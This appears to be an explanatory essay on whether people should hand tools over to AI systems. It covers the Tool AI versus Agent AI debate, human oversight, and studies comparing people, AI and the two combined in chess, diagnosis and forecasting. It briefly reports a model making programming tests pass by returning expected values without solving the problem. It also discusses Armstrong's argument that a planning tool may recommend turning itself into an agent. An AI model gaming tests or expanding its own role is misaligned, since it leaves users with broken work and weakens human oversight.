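# Should people step aside when an AI can use tools better than they can?

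## What is the argument for stepping aside?

AI systems now operate many of the tools that people built for themselves, including code editors, web browsers, trading systems and vehicles. When an AI uses a tool better than people do, someone has to decide who gets to use it and whether the AI must wait for a person's approval before it acts. One answer is that people should step aside because their involvement only makes the work slower or worse. No single text makes this argument in full. Its parts come from a debate that began in the early 2010s about whether advanced AI should advise or act, and from writing on automation and on how people might lose control of AI systems.

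Suppose a payment page crashes whenever a customer enters a foreign postcode. A programmer who reads the code, asks an AI for its opinion and types the correction is an AI-assisted human, meaning a person who decides after seeing the AI's output. If the AI opens the files, writes the correction and runs the tests, but waits for the programmer to press a key before each command, the programmer is a human in the loop, meaning someone whose approval the process needs before it continues. If the AI finds the fault, fixes it and puts the new version into service without any person changing the result, the arrangement is called AI alone.

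Programmers already choose between these arrangements. Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, sells a coding agent called Claude Code, which used to ask permission before most actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains why the company made auto mode the default on several of its plans. Users had been approving 97% of the permission prompts, and business customers in auto mode shipped about 25% more code changes than other business customers. Anthropic suspects that approval had become a habit, but the 97% does not show that people had stopped reading the prompts, since most of the approved commands were probably harmless. Part of the 25% may also reflect which programmers chose auto mode, unless the company assigned it at random. People also mix the arrangements. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s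 Claude Code*, a report on an Anthropic study of early 2026, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often.

### Tool AI and Agent AI

The usual terms, "tool" and "agent", come from a dispute over charitable giving. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend a research group that warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. One of his objections was that the group had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can take that route, ask for another or ignore the suggestion.

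Karnofsky described the difference between a Tool AI and an Agent AI as two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. For a driver, P might be a short journey, D the map and traffic reports, and A a route. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent executes A, as a self-driving taxi does. A Tool AI therefore only gives information or advice, which a person acts on, whereas an Agent AI takes actions itself, including using other tools.

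Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always have a program stop after calculating what to do, because most software keeps that step separate from carrying it out. He expected even an artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, to run as a tool by default. He also thought it would be far safer as a tool, since neither of the tool's instructions gives it a reason to mislead its user.

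### The argument in four premises

The case for stepping aside denies that this division of labour is worth its price. It runs as follows:

1. The AI uses the tool better than any person does, with or without AI help.
2. A person's use of the tool takes up something scarce, such as the tool itself, time or attention.
3. The AI pursues the right aim.
4. Only the result matters.

Therefore human use of the tool is a misallocation. It spends something scarce and gets a worse result for it.

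The conclusion is hard to reject for someone who accepts all four premises, so the disagreement is about the premises, and people raise a different kind of objection to each.

Premise 1 has to be tested by experiment. To meet it, an AI must outperform both an unaided programmer and one who has seen the AI's advice. The size of the task also matters, since the premise could be true of reading a scan but not of running a radiology department. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) distinguishes collaboration tools from automation tools, which are closed systems that replace human expertise in one function, as an automatic gearbox does. Its example is a radiology AI that its makers designed for automation, although the full scope of a radiologist's work can't currently be automated.

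The objections to premise 2 are economic. If an astronomer uses an observatory's only large telescope for an hour, the observatory loses an hour of the AI's observing, but a programmer who opens a second copy of a code editor takes nothing from anyone, except perhaps their own time. Even when the tool is scarce, the loss depends on what else the person and the AI could have done with the hour.

Premise 3 is open to a safety objection. If the AI pursues the wrong aim, its skill with the tool makes the outcome worse, and premise 1 becomes a reason for people to keep the controls. Oversight, people's ability to watch, correct or stop an AI system, can then be worth the effort even if a check seldom changes anything.

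Premise 4 is an ethical claim. A town's residents may have good reason to vote on their own budget even if an AI would have drawn up a better one. Someone who rejects premise 4 for this reason can still grant that the AI is more skilful and perfectly well-intentioned.

Much of the writing behind this argument predicts what will happen without recommending it. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) calls the choice between agents that automate whole jobs and tools that assist people "a false choice". It argues that agents will provide value that tools cannot, so somebody will build them. The three wrote for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy. Drago, the co-founder of another AI company, Workshop Labs, answers that people can still choose which technologies to develop first. Even if Barnett and colleagues are right about what will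 happen, the handover may not be good, because people could lose tasks that they would have done better or had good reason to keep.

### Three senses of "better served"

The claim that a task is "better served" by the AI can mean three things. The result may be better by whatever measure the task sets, the AI may better achieve the objective that its training or instructions gave it, or the arrangement may be good for the people who live with it.

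Output, the system's goals and the person's interests can favour different answers about who should do a task. Suppose an AI writes better essays than a school pupil does, even a pupil with AI help. Judged by output, the AI should write the essay. The system's goals also favour this if its objective is a high mark. If its objective is that the pupil should learn to write, its goals, and in most cases the pupil's interests, favour leaving the work to the pupil, even though the AI is just as skilled.

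Working systems show the same split between passing a test and doing what the user needs. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues superhuman AI would destroy humanity, gives an example on the page *Aren’t AIs just tools?*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, occasionally made a programming test pass by returning the exact value the test expected, without solving the general problem. This behaviour fitted what training had rewarded, but it left the user with code that would fail on cases the tests didn't cover.

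Even Google Maps is less harmless than it looks. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that Google presumably tunes it for usage and advertising revenue, and that it changes the world through the drivers who follow its directions. When many drivers each take the route that is best for them, they can make the roads slower for everyone, an effect known as Braess's paradox. The product could therefore meet its commercial goals while making traffic worse for drivers.

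Premises 3 and 4 are meant to close these gaps. Premise 3 ties the AI's goals to what people want from the task. Premise 4 is that people have no further interest in who does it. Without premises 3 and 4, the first two support only the claim that the output would improve.

### Why agents tend to beat tools

Gwern gives the fullest case that Karnofsky's arrangement will not last. Part of the case is about demand. Drivers want to reach their destination without driving, and they accept advice about the route, however good, only while nothing better is available. Gwern allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but argues that the pressure for it will remain.

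The other economic point is that a person's checks limit how much a faster AI can speed up the work. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. Suppose the payment-page repair takes 100 minutes, split evenly between the programmer's checks and the AI's work. An AI ten times faster would do its share in 5 minutes, but the total would fall only to 55. However fast the AI is, the total can't fall below 50 minutes, so the repair can't be more than twice as fast. In general, if checks take up a share *h* of the original time and the AI becomes *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*), which never exceeds 1/*h*.

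The same sum shows why the temptation to drop the person grows as AI improves:

| Speed of the AI | Total with checks | Total without checks | Speed-up from dropping the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at first | 100 minutes | 50 minutes | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 55 minutes | 5 minutes | 11 times |
| 100 times faster | 50.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 101 times |

With gains of this size, Gwern argues, a firm may replace the person with an AI that is worse in many other respects. Gwern's own illustration is high-frequency trading, where a person responsible for half the delay in each decision would be a crippling handicap. (Chess played by people with computers is another of Gwern's examples.)

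The calculation is sound, but the ceiling depends on how long the checks take, and a person can check in less time. If the programmer spends 5 minutes reading only the finished correction, the faster AI brings the whole job down to 10 minutes with a human still in the loop. Amdahl's law also accounts only for time. A check that stops a faulty correction from closing the payment page for a day is worth far more than the 50 minutes it takes. Gwern's trading example supports both sides here. When the software of the trading firm Knight Capital went wrong, Gwern notes, an industry that could not have many people in its loops was badly placed to step in before the losses mounted. Amdahl's law is good support for premise 2 but has no bearing on premise 3.

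Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An Agent AI can do everything a Tool AI can, because it can choose to only communicate. Adding options cannot lower the value of the best one, so the Agent AI does as well as the Tool AI when acting would not help and better when it would.

Gwern himself assumes that the agent has enough data to learn where action is useless and a long enough horizon to benefit from its experiments. The proof needs more than this. It compares the best an agent could do with the best a tool could do, but a deployed agent does whatever its training has led it to do. The agent's larger set of options also includes worse ones, such as directly breaking a payment system that an adviser would have no access to. The proof needs a measure of what is "best" too, so it relies on premise 3 as heavily as the main argument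 does. Even if all this is granted, the proof does not show that people should step aside, because an agent can also ask a person and leave the decision to them, and the proof does not establish how often it should.

Gwern also claims that agency makes a system more intelligent as well as more useful. Karnofsky's tool works from a fixed data set, perhaps with a short list of safe ways to collect more, and Gwern thinks this puts it at a disadvantage. A system that must find the point on a line where one category changes to another needs roughly 1,000 randomly chosen examples to reduce its error to one in a thousand. If it can choose each example itself, it needs only about ten, because each one can halve the stretch of line left to search. The difference is even greater with a robot arm. A record of random arm movements contains almost no successful grips, so a system limited to that record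 has almost nothing to learn from, while an agent can try a movement, see what happens and improve on it.

AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, fits the pattern. It first learned to predict the moves of human players, then became superhuman by playing against itself. This is evidence for letting a system act while it learns, but who should act afterwards is a separate question. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, a member of the DeepMind team still placed the program's stones on the board.

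Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a capable enough Tool AI might stop being only a tool because of the plans it recommends. If its controller asks for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, those resources include the AI, which may be the most effective of them. Armstrong concludes that for almost any goal, the best plan will be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. The AI's role as an agent doesn't have to be explicit in the plan. The plan might only arrange for people to consult the AI often and always follow its advice, which would have much the same effect.

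In the discussion below the post, one reader objected that a tool told to do a finite job and stop would stop. Someone replied that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. Both have a point. A route finder never has Armstrong's problem, because all of its options are routes. The problem arises for planners that can consider changes to their own role. A defender of the argument in the same thread granted that the real question was how far such a toy example generalises.

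In 2023 contributors to the discussion forum LessWrong compared these positions as forecasts in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*. One credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI, systems that produce text and leave the acting to people, but thought Gwern's forecast was proving more accurate because developers were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could. Events since then favour Gwern more clearly. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Adoption on that scale is good evidence that people find agents worth having, but weaker evidence for premise 1, because by Gwern's own reasoning people may choose an agent for its speed or cost even when its work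 is worse.

### Could people be made to keep up?

These arguments compare AI with people as they are now, but Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, would rather enhance people's abilities. In his essay *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) described as enthusiastic about technology but more cautious about AI, he predicts that someone will eventually build a superintelligence that thinks a thousand times faster than humans, unless a world government is powerful enough to prevent it. Buterin wrote that "no combination of humans using tools with their hands" could compete with such a system. As a first step, he proposed brain-computer interfaces, which link the nervous system directly to a machine and might cut the exchange between person and computer from seconds to milliseconds. Later steps could include biological improvements to the brain and, eventually, running human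 minds on computers.

Buterin therefore accepts something close to premise 1 for people with hand-held tools, but tries to make it false for the people who come after them. His motive relates to premise 4. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he said that even if AI didn't kill anyone or help set up a totalitarian state, people would still end up as pets, with no say in the future.

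Amdahl's law applies to this remedy too. Suppose the programmer spends 5 of the 50 minutes of checking on moving information between the screen and their head, and the other 45 on thinking. With the tenfold faster AI, a perfect interface would shorten the job from 55 minutes to 50. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, another page of their book's supplement, that screens already deliver information in a form the brain absorbs well. To load knowledge faster than reading does, they argue, an interface would have to work directly with thoughts and beliefs, in a format that scientists are far from decoding.

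Their main objection is timing. They grant that engineers with enough skill could build a cyborg horse as fast as the fastest racing car, but not before the racing car or at around the same time, even with a head start of two to twenty years on the first mass-market automobile. Whatever an interface did for a person, an AI could do at a far greater scale. They still want research on human enhancement to go ahead, because cleverer people might find some other way out of the danger, but they do not regard it as a substitute for halting AI development.

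Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, also expected the interfaces to arrive too late, and doubted that they would help even if they came in time. He said that someone who wants to fly from New York to London as fast as possible does not build a machine around a bird. Buterin answered that flight is easy to specify, while success in the human world depends heavily on politics and social judgement, and evolution has prepared people well for both. He added that developers already build their aeroplane around a bird, since they train AI on text and video that people made. The second answer is weaker, because it shows that people helped to make the machine, not that they would contribute while it runs. The first would matter if AI systems stayed poor at social judgement, and Buterin conceded that competition might eventually remove the human part.

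Buterin (2026) makes more immediate proposals in *AI With Us, Not Without Us*. He asks for AI that works as a bicycle for the mind, rather than a car in which the passenger goes to sleep. He would not give an agent the private key that controls a person's cryptocurrency, even to pay for a coffee, because something on the internet might trick it. He wants the owner to decide beforehand which actions the agent may take alone and which need confirmation from a person or a second, independent model.

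## Do people with AI do better than AI alone?

To test premise 1, a study needs scores on the same task for people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. Several of the best-known studies have only two of the three. We can't tell whether a doctor would have improved on the AI's answer if the study didn't test people with AI, or whether the doctor made that answer worse if it didn't test AI alone. The strongest evidence against premise 1 would be complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

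### Chess

In 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue, world chess champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with a computer at each player's side. Kasparov called the format Advanced Chess. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, a 2010 essay in the *New York Review of Books*, he recalled that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. The Advanced Chess match ended 3–3 because the computers cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. This suggests that a shared tool can narrow the gap between two experts, but the match has little bearing on premise 1 because no computer played alone.

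In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" chess tournament, open to people, programs and any combination of the two. According to Kasparov's essay, teams of people and computers dominated even the strongest programs. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers, who finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in getting their computers to look deeply into positions, which mattered more than the grandmasters' greater skill at chess.

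Teams of humans and chess programs came to be called centaurs, and people disagree about when the human stopped helping. In November 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen, who had used freestyle chess as a model of future work, wrote on his blog that the turning point might be close. Data from the computer scientist Kenneth Regan still placed centaur games among the most accurate ever played, but members of a computer chess forum suspected that the advantage had just disappeared. A year later Kevin Kelly was more confident in centaurs, writing in *Wired* that they had won 53 games at the 2014 Freestyle Battle, while programs alone had won 42. In 2017 a program called Zor won another freestyle event, the Ultimate Challenge, and the best centaur came third.

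The human contribution probably became too small to measure at some point in the 2010s, but these results don't establish when. The number of wins depends on how many centaurs and programs entered and how powerful their computers were, and a few games can decide a tournament. Correspondence chess, whose main federation lets players consult programs for days over a move, can't settle the date either, because nearly every top-level game is now a draw whether or not the human helps.

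This is probably because a person can improve on a program only by recognising a kind of mistake it makes. As the programs improved, they made fewer such mistakes, and people who overruled them more often replaced a good move with a worse one. Chess suits AI alone unusually well, since the rules never change, both players see the whole board and the result is clear. Even so, centaurs were still winning tournaments years after a computer had beaten the world champion. An AI can therefore be better than any unaided person while premise 1 is still false, because a person using the AI is better still.

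### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for the same pattern across many tasks. They pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. From these they obtained 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, with a small correction for sample size. A positive *g* here means that the combination of person and AI did better than whatever the researchers compared it with.

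| Combination of person and AI compared with | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, all experiments | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
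| The better of the two, creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI help usually improved people's results, but someone who cared only about the score would, on average, have done better to use the better partner alone. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size (*g*) of −0.23 puts the average combined result at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's solo results. Where the AI was the better partner, the average combined result was at about the 29th percentile.

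In one experiment in the collection, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task overall are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, but their data don't establish why the pattern occurs.

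The contrast between deciding and creating is less certain. Only 34 effect sizes came from creative tasks, and their average gain could be due to chance, although chance does not easily explain the difference between creative tasks and decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that making a picture or a document takes both inspiration, which people may supply better, and routine filling-in, which an AI does well. About 85% of the effect sizes came from decisions, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's input. The overall average therefore mostly describes one arrangement, in which a person sees an AI's choice from a short list and then makes their own.

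The average is also slightly harsh on people working with AI, because it compares them with whichever did better alone. A manager has to choose between the two before seeing the results, and part of any winner's lead is luck. The results also varied enormously. Almost 98% of the variation between effect sizes reflected real differences between the experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any single task. Only three of the experiments assigned each part of the work in advance to either a person or the AI. Those showed a small gain, which again could be due to chance.

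The last of these experiments appeared about seven months after ChatGPT's public release. If the pattern has held since then, each improvement in AI has increased the number of tasks where adding a person lowers the score. Later studies tested this with much stronger systems.

### Diagnosis

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known medical result, from a trial run in late 2023. Fifty American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases adapted from real patients. Half of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the others had only the usual sources. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in marked the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference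 that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone three times on the same cases, and it scored 92%.

The trial includes all three arrangements, but only two were part of the randomised comparison. The researchers had also refined their instructions for GPT-4 working alone, while the physicians typed whatever they thought of. Stronger models have long since replaced GPT-4, but the trial still shows that access to an excellent adviser is not enough to improve people's answers.

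In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues, a group that included several of the same researchers, tried changing how doctors and AI worked together. They used the same cases but gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for collaborating. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case. The AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed, criticised every diagnosis on both lists, and invited discussion. Of the 70 clinicians, the 27 who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own scored 85%, and the 43 who answered first scored 82% after seeing it. Clinicians with only conventional resources scored 75%.

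AI alone scored between 87% and 90%, depending on which of the paper's figures is used, and did not differ significantly from the assisted clinicians. This does not show that they were equal, because the trial was designed to detect a ten-point gap between its two groups and could easily have missed a smaller one. The 75% also seems to come from the first answers of the 43 clinicians who saw the AI's analysis afterwards, so their improvement may be partly due to taking a second look at the case.

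Even with these reservations, the two trials can be compared, because unassisted doctors scored almost the same in both, and so did the AI. Yet AI help added two points in the earlier trial and seven to ten in the later one. Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow for the larger gain. Practice could also have contributed, since 39% of their clinicians used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% of the physicians in the earlier trial. With AI help, doctors in the later trial closed roughly half or more of the gap with the AI but did not surpass it.

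Doctors also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked how often all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis. This happened in 3% of cases when the AI went first and 48% when the clinician had already entered an answer, which suggests that the AI was partly repeating what it had read.

The widest reported gap between doctors and AI comes from a test of Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a language model that plays a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who resists expensive tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI reads a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests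 or commits to a diagnosis. Another language model has the full case file and gives only the information requested. If a requested test isn't in the file, this model invents a plausible result, because a refusal would give away which tests matter. A separate model grades the final diagnosis against the published one.

In the 2025 version of the study, MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, or 85.5% at its most accurate setting, while generalist physicians diagnosed 20%. Those physicians worked without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. In the study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, physicians with textbooks and online references diagnosed 36% of the cases correctly, compared with 22% for physicians without references and 83% for MAI-DxO, according to EconoTimes'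 *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The reported results are strong evidence that MAI-DxO beats an unaided generalist on these cases, but they include no doctors who used the system. If reference works alone raise a doctor's score by 14 points, a doctor with MAI-DxO might have scored far above 36%. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston in which patients will talk to the system. According to EconoTimes, researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations, so this study would not test doctors using the system either.

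Two screening trials have the opposite gap, because neither had a group in which the AI worked alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. AI support also cut the reading work by 44%. In a trial of 685 colonoscopies, AI help raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Both trials were randomised and took place in real clinics, which makes them better evidence of practical benefit than any set of written cases. The missing comparison matters little for colonoscopy, because someone has to steer the instrument and remove the growth, but without it we can't tell whether radiologists with AI read mammograms better than AI alone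 would.

Sánchez concludes that AI help improves detection but not open-ended diagnosis. Sánchez bases the conclusion about diagnosis on Goh and colleagues' trial and does not consider Everett and colleagues' better result. On the present evidence, assisted doctors can come close to AI alone when the collaboration is carefully designed.

### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting allows a comparison outside the laboratory, with skilled professionals and clear outcomes. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. It ranks one from Google DeepMind among its best tools, according to Agence France-Presse's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, published in November 2026. The official forecast is therefore made by people with AI, who can consult DeepMind's model alongside others before deciding for themselves.

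In September 2026, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared DeepMind's AI model with the official forecasts in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. Through 6 September, the model had predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days ahead, and had predicted their strength about as well. The experts who made the official forecasts had the model's output and a great deal of other information, but their path forecasts would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model.

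The comparison includes no unaided forecasters, who hardly exist any more, and it covers only part of one season, so it includes few storms. Choosing the best of many models afterwards also overstates how good that model is. Still, this is some of the strongest evidence for premise 1, because the forecasters were experts with years of practice and strong reasons to be accurate. They also do work that the comparison leaves out, such as judging what a forecast means for a particular stretch of coast.

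### Sending each question to the better judge

An organisation could keep the AI's answer where the AI is reliable and ask a person only about the rest. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using 1,886 questions on general knowledge, science, long documents and the detection of deception. More than 420 people recruited online and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered the questions and rated their own confidence. The researchers used part of the data to set rules for choosing between the human and AI answers, then tried the rules on 952 other questions.

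Of the 952 questions, the AI alone got 68.9% right and the people's majority answer got 49.9%. The best rule for choosing between the two reached 69.3%, about four more questions than the AI alone. The study was far too small to show that a gain of this size was real. The people did not see the AI's answers in this version of the test, so the 69.3% does not measure how well people do with AI assistance.

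Two things limited the combination. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect way of choosing between their answers would have reached only about 78%. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception tasks, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Choosing perfectly would still have beaten the AI alone by nine points, which is a large gain for many purposes. The people could therefore have helped, but it was hard to tell when to ask them.

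Xu and colleagues tested people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI's help on the questions where the AI was least sure of itself. On 122 of these, unaided people scored 28.4% and the AI scored 37.7%. People who saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, scored 38.3%. Their lead over the AI was less than one question, and most of their improvement over unaided people came from questions the AI alone had answered correctly.

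In another kind of help, the AI broke each question into smaller ones and gave people those it was unsure about. This raised scores by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual searches, but lowered them by about 42 on graduate-level science. It didn't help with detecting deception, because the smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening in one case, and never about whether anyone in it was being deceptive.

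### The evidence against premise 1

In both chess and bird identification, combining people with an AI that was better than them, or close to it, beat either alone. Xu and colleagues sometimes found the same. On the 122 difficult questions, using a rule to choose between the person and the AI clearly beat both when the researchers analyzed individual people's answers, but not when they used majority votes. They also cite a 2025 study of fact-checking led by Rishub Jain, who also led theirs. Simply showing people the AI's output had often failed, but Jain's team got better results than either people or AI alone by sorting questions between them and giving people carefully chosen help.

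People's expertise also matters. Xu and colleagues tested members of the public on questions that included doctoral-level science, and say experts might have produced very different results. Premise 1 is about any person, so results from people with no training in a subject can't establish it for that subject.

People may still have the most to add in research. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

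This fits what Vaccaro and colleagues suspected about creative tasks. At the start of a hard problem, somebody has to choose an approach without a list of options or a known answer. Alpöge's account is evidence that an expert was useful at that stage, on a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years. But a single success has no comparison group, so it can't show whether Claude would have found the proof without Alpöge, perhaps later or by another route. Alpöge also describes the balance between expert and AI changing as the work went on, so Premise 1 could be false when a project begins and become true before it ends.

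### What an average score can settle

These experiments can show whether a person's involvement raised or lowered the score for a particular task, group of people and way of working. That is enough to refute the common assumption that an AI with a person always does better than an AI alone. It may also be enough to decide who should do a narrow job that comes up thousands of times in the same form, provided the mistakes are all about equally serious.

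People with AI often do no better than AI alone, but average scores can hide differences in how serious their mistakes are. For example, if an AI reads 1,000 scans, it might get 950 right but miss 10 cancers. A doctor using the same AI might get only 940 right, but miss 4 cancers and raise false alarms on the other 56 scans. The AI has the better average, but most patients would choose the doctor. Everett and colleagues found a difference of this kind in their trial, where AI help did most to reduce the number of very low scores. An average doesn't show this, because one large improvement to a bad answer can raise it as much as small improvements to several good ones.

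A fixed task also leaves out the work of deciding what the task is. Goh and colleagues picked six cases from a set of 105, left out the very simple and the extremely rare, and gave the physicians the history, examination and laboratory results in writing. In a clinic, somebody has to get the history from the patient and notice when the complaint on the form isn't the main problem. Microsoft's test includes some of this work because whoever is being tested must ask for information, although a language model answers in place of the patient. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*, reports on a study of emergency patients in which o1, an older OpenAI model, still diagnosed more accurately than the doctors, though diagnosis is only part of an emergency doctor's work.

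Average accuracy is least useful for judging the risk of rare disasters, because a test can count only the failures that occur while it runs. If an AI made a catastrophic mistake once in 10,000 decisions, a test of 952 questions would reveal no such mistake about nine times out of ten.

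## Why can adding a person make the result worse?

An expert who can see an AI's answer can still score lower than the AI. This is odd, because more evidence can't hurt someone who weighs it correctly. A doctor who has seen the AI's diagnosis and also talked to the patient knows something the AI doesn't, so the doctor should do at least as well as the AI and usually better. If people weighed evidence correctly, premise 1 would be false wherever a person had useful information of their own.

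Two opinions together can be far more informative than one. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of the people who don't. A flag from either one, considered alone, means only a 6.5% chance of disease, because there are so many healthy people that most flags are false alarms. When both flag the same patient, the chance rises to 83%.

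The 83% is right only if the doctor and the AI make their mistakes independently. If both are reacting to the same shadow on the X-ray, the AI's flag adds no information and the chance of disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who overlooks this will be 83% sure of something that is probably false. Treating two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence is called correlation neglect.

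### A model of shared evidence

Amin and colleagues study this mistake with a model in which a person and an AI estimate the same unknown number. Both have a set of cues, each equal to the true number plus a random error. In a diagnosis, the cues might be a blood test, a detail of a scan and a remark by the patient. The person and the AI each average their own cues, then the person sees both averages and gives a final answer.

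The model measures the quality of each estimate by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. An estimate based on more cues is more precise. Information overlap, the share of the AI's cues that the person already has, measures how much the two estimates have in common. If the AI has 30 cues and the person knows 15 of them, the overlap is 0.5, however many other cues the person has.

Amin and colleagues show that the effect of AI help on a person's accuracy splits into two parts:

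*gain from AI help = value of the AI's new information − penalty for misusing it*

The value is how much someone who weighed evidence perfectly would improve by seeing the AI's estimate as well as their own. It grows with the AI's precision and shrinks as the AI's information overlaps with the person's, so even a very accurate AI adds little for an expert who already has the same cues. The penalty is how far the person's actual answer falls short of the one they would have given by weighing the evidence perfectly. If the penalty is larger than the value, the person would have done better without the AI. This split holds exactly for squared error and several other standard error measures.

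Adding a person doesn't make the result worse if that person perfectly weighs the AI's advice against their own cues. Amin and colleagues find that including such a person is better than automation, except when the AI already has every cue the person has, in which case the two tie.

But if a person knows how precise both estimates are and assumes that they share no cues, there is always a level of AI precision above which the AI does better alone. This holds only if the estimates do share some cues, because otherwise the person's assumption is true and does no harm. The result also assumes that people do not get better at using AI as the AI improves.

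### From helping to hurting

Suppose the person has 20 cues and the AI has 30, including 15 of the person's. Before seeing the cues, neither knows anything about the answer, which statisticians call a flat prior. If we set the person's precision at 1, the AI's is 1.5. The overlap, meaning the share of the AI's cues that the person also has, is 0.5. A better AI with 38 cues, including 19 of the person's, has a precision of 1.9, and the overlap is still 0.5.

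In the table, *p* is the person's precision, *a* is the AI's, λ is the overlap, and *n* = (1 − λ)²/(1/*a* − λ²/*p*) is the precision of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge.

| Who answers | Expected squared error | AI precision 1.5 | AI precision 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1/*p* | 1 | 1 |
| AI alone | 1/*a* | 0.667 | 0.526 |
| Person who double-counts | 1/(*p* + *a*) + 2λ*a*/(*p* + *a*)² | 0.640 | 0.571 |
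| Person who weighs ideally | 1/(*p* + *n*) | 0.625 | 0.525 |

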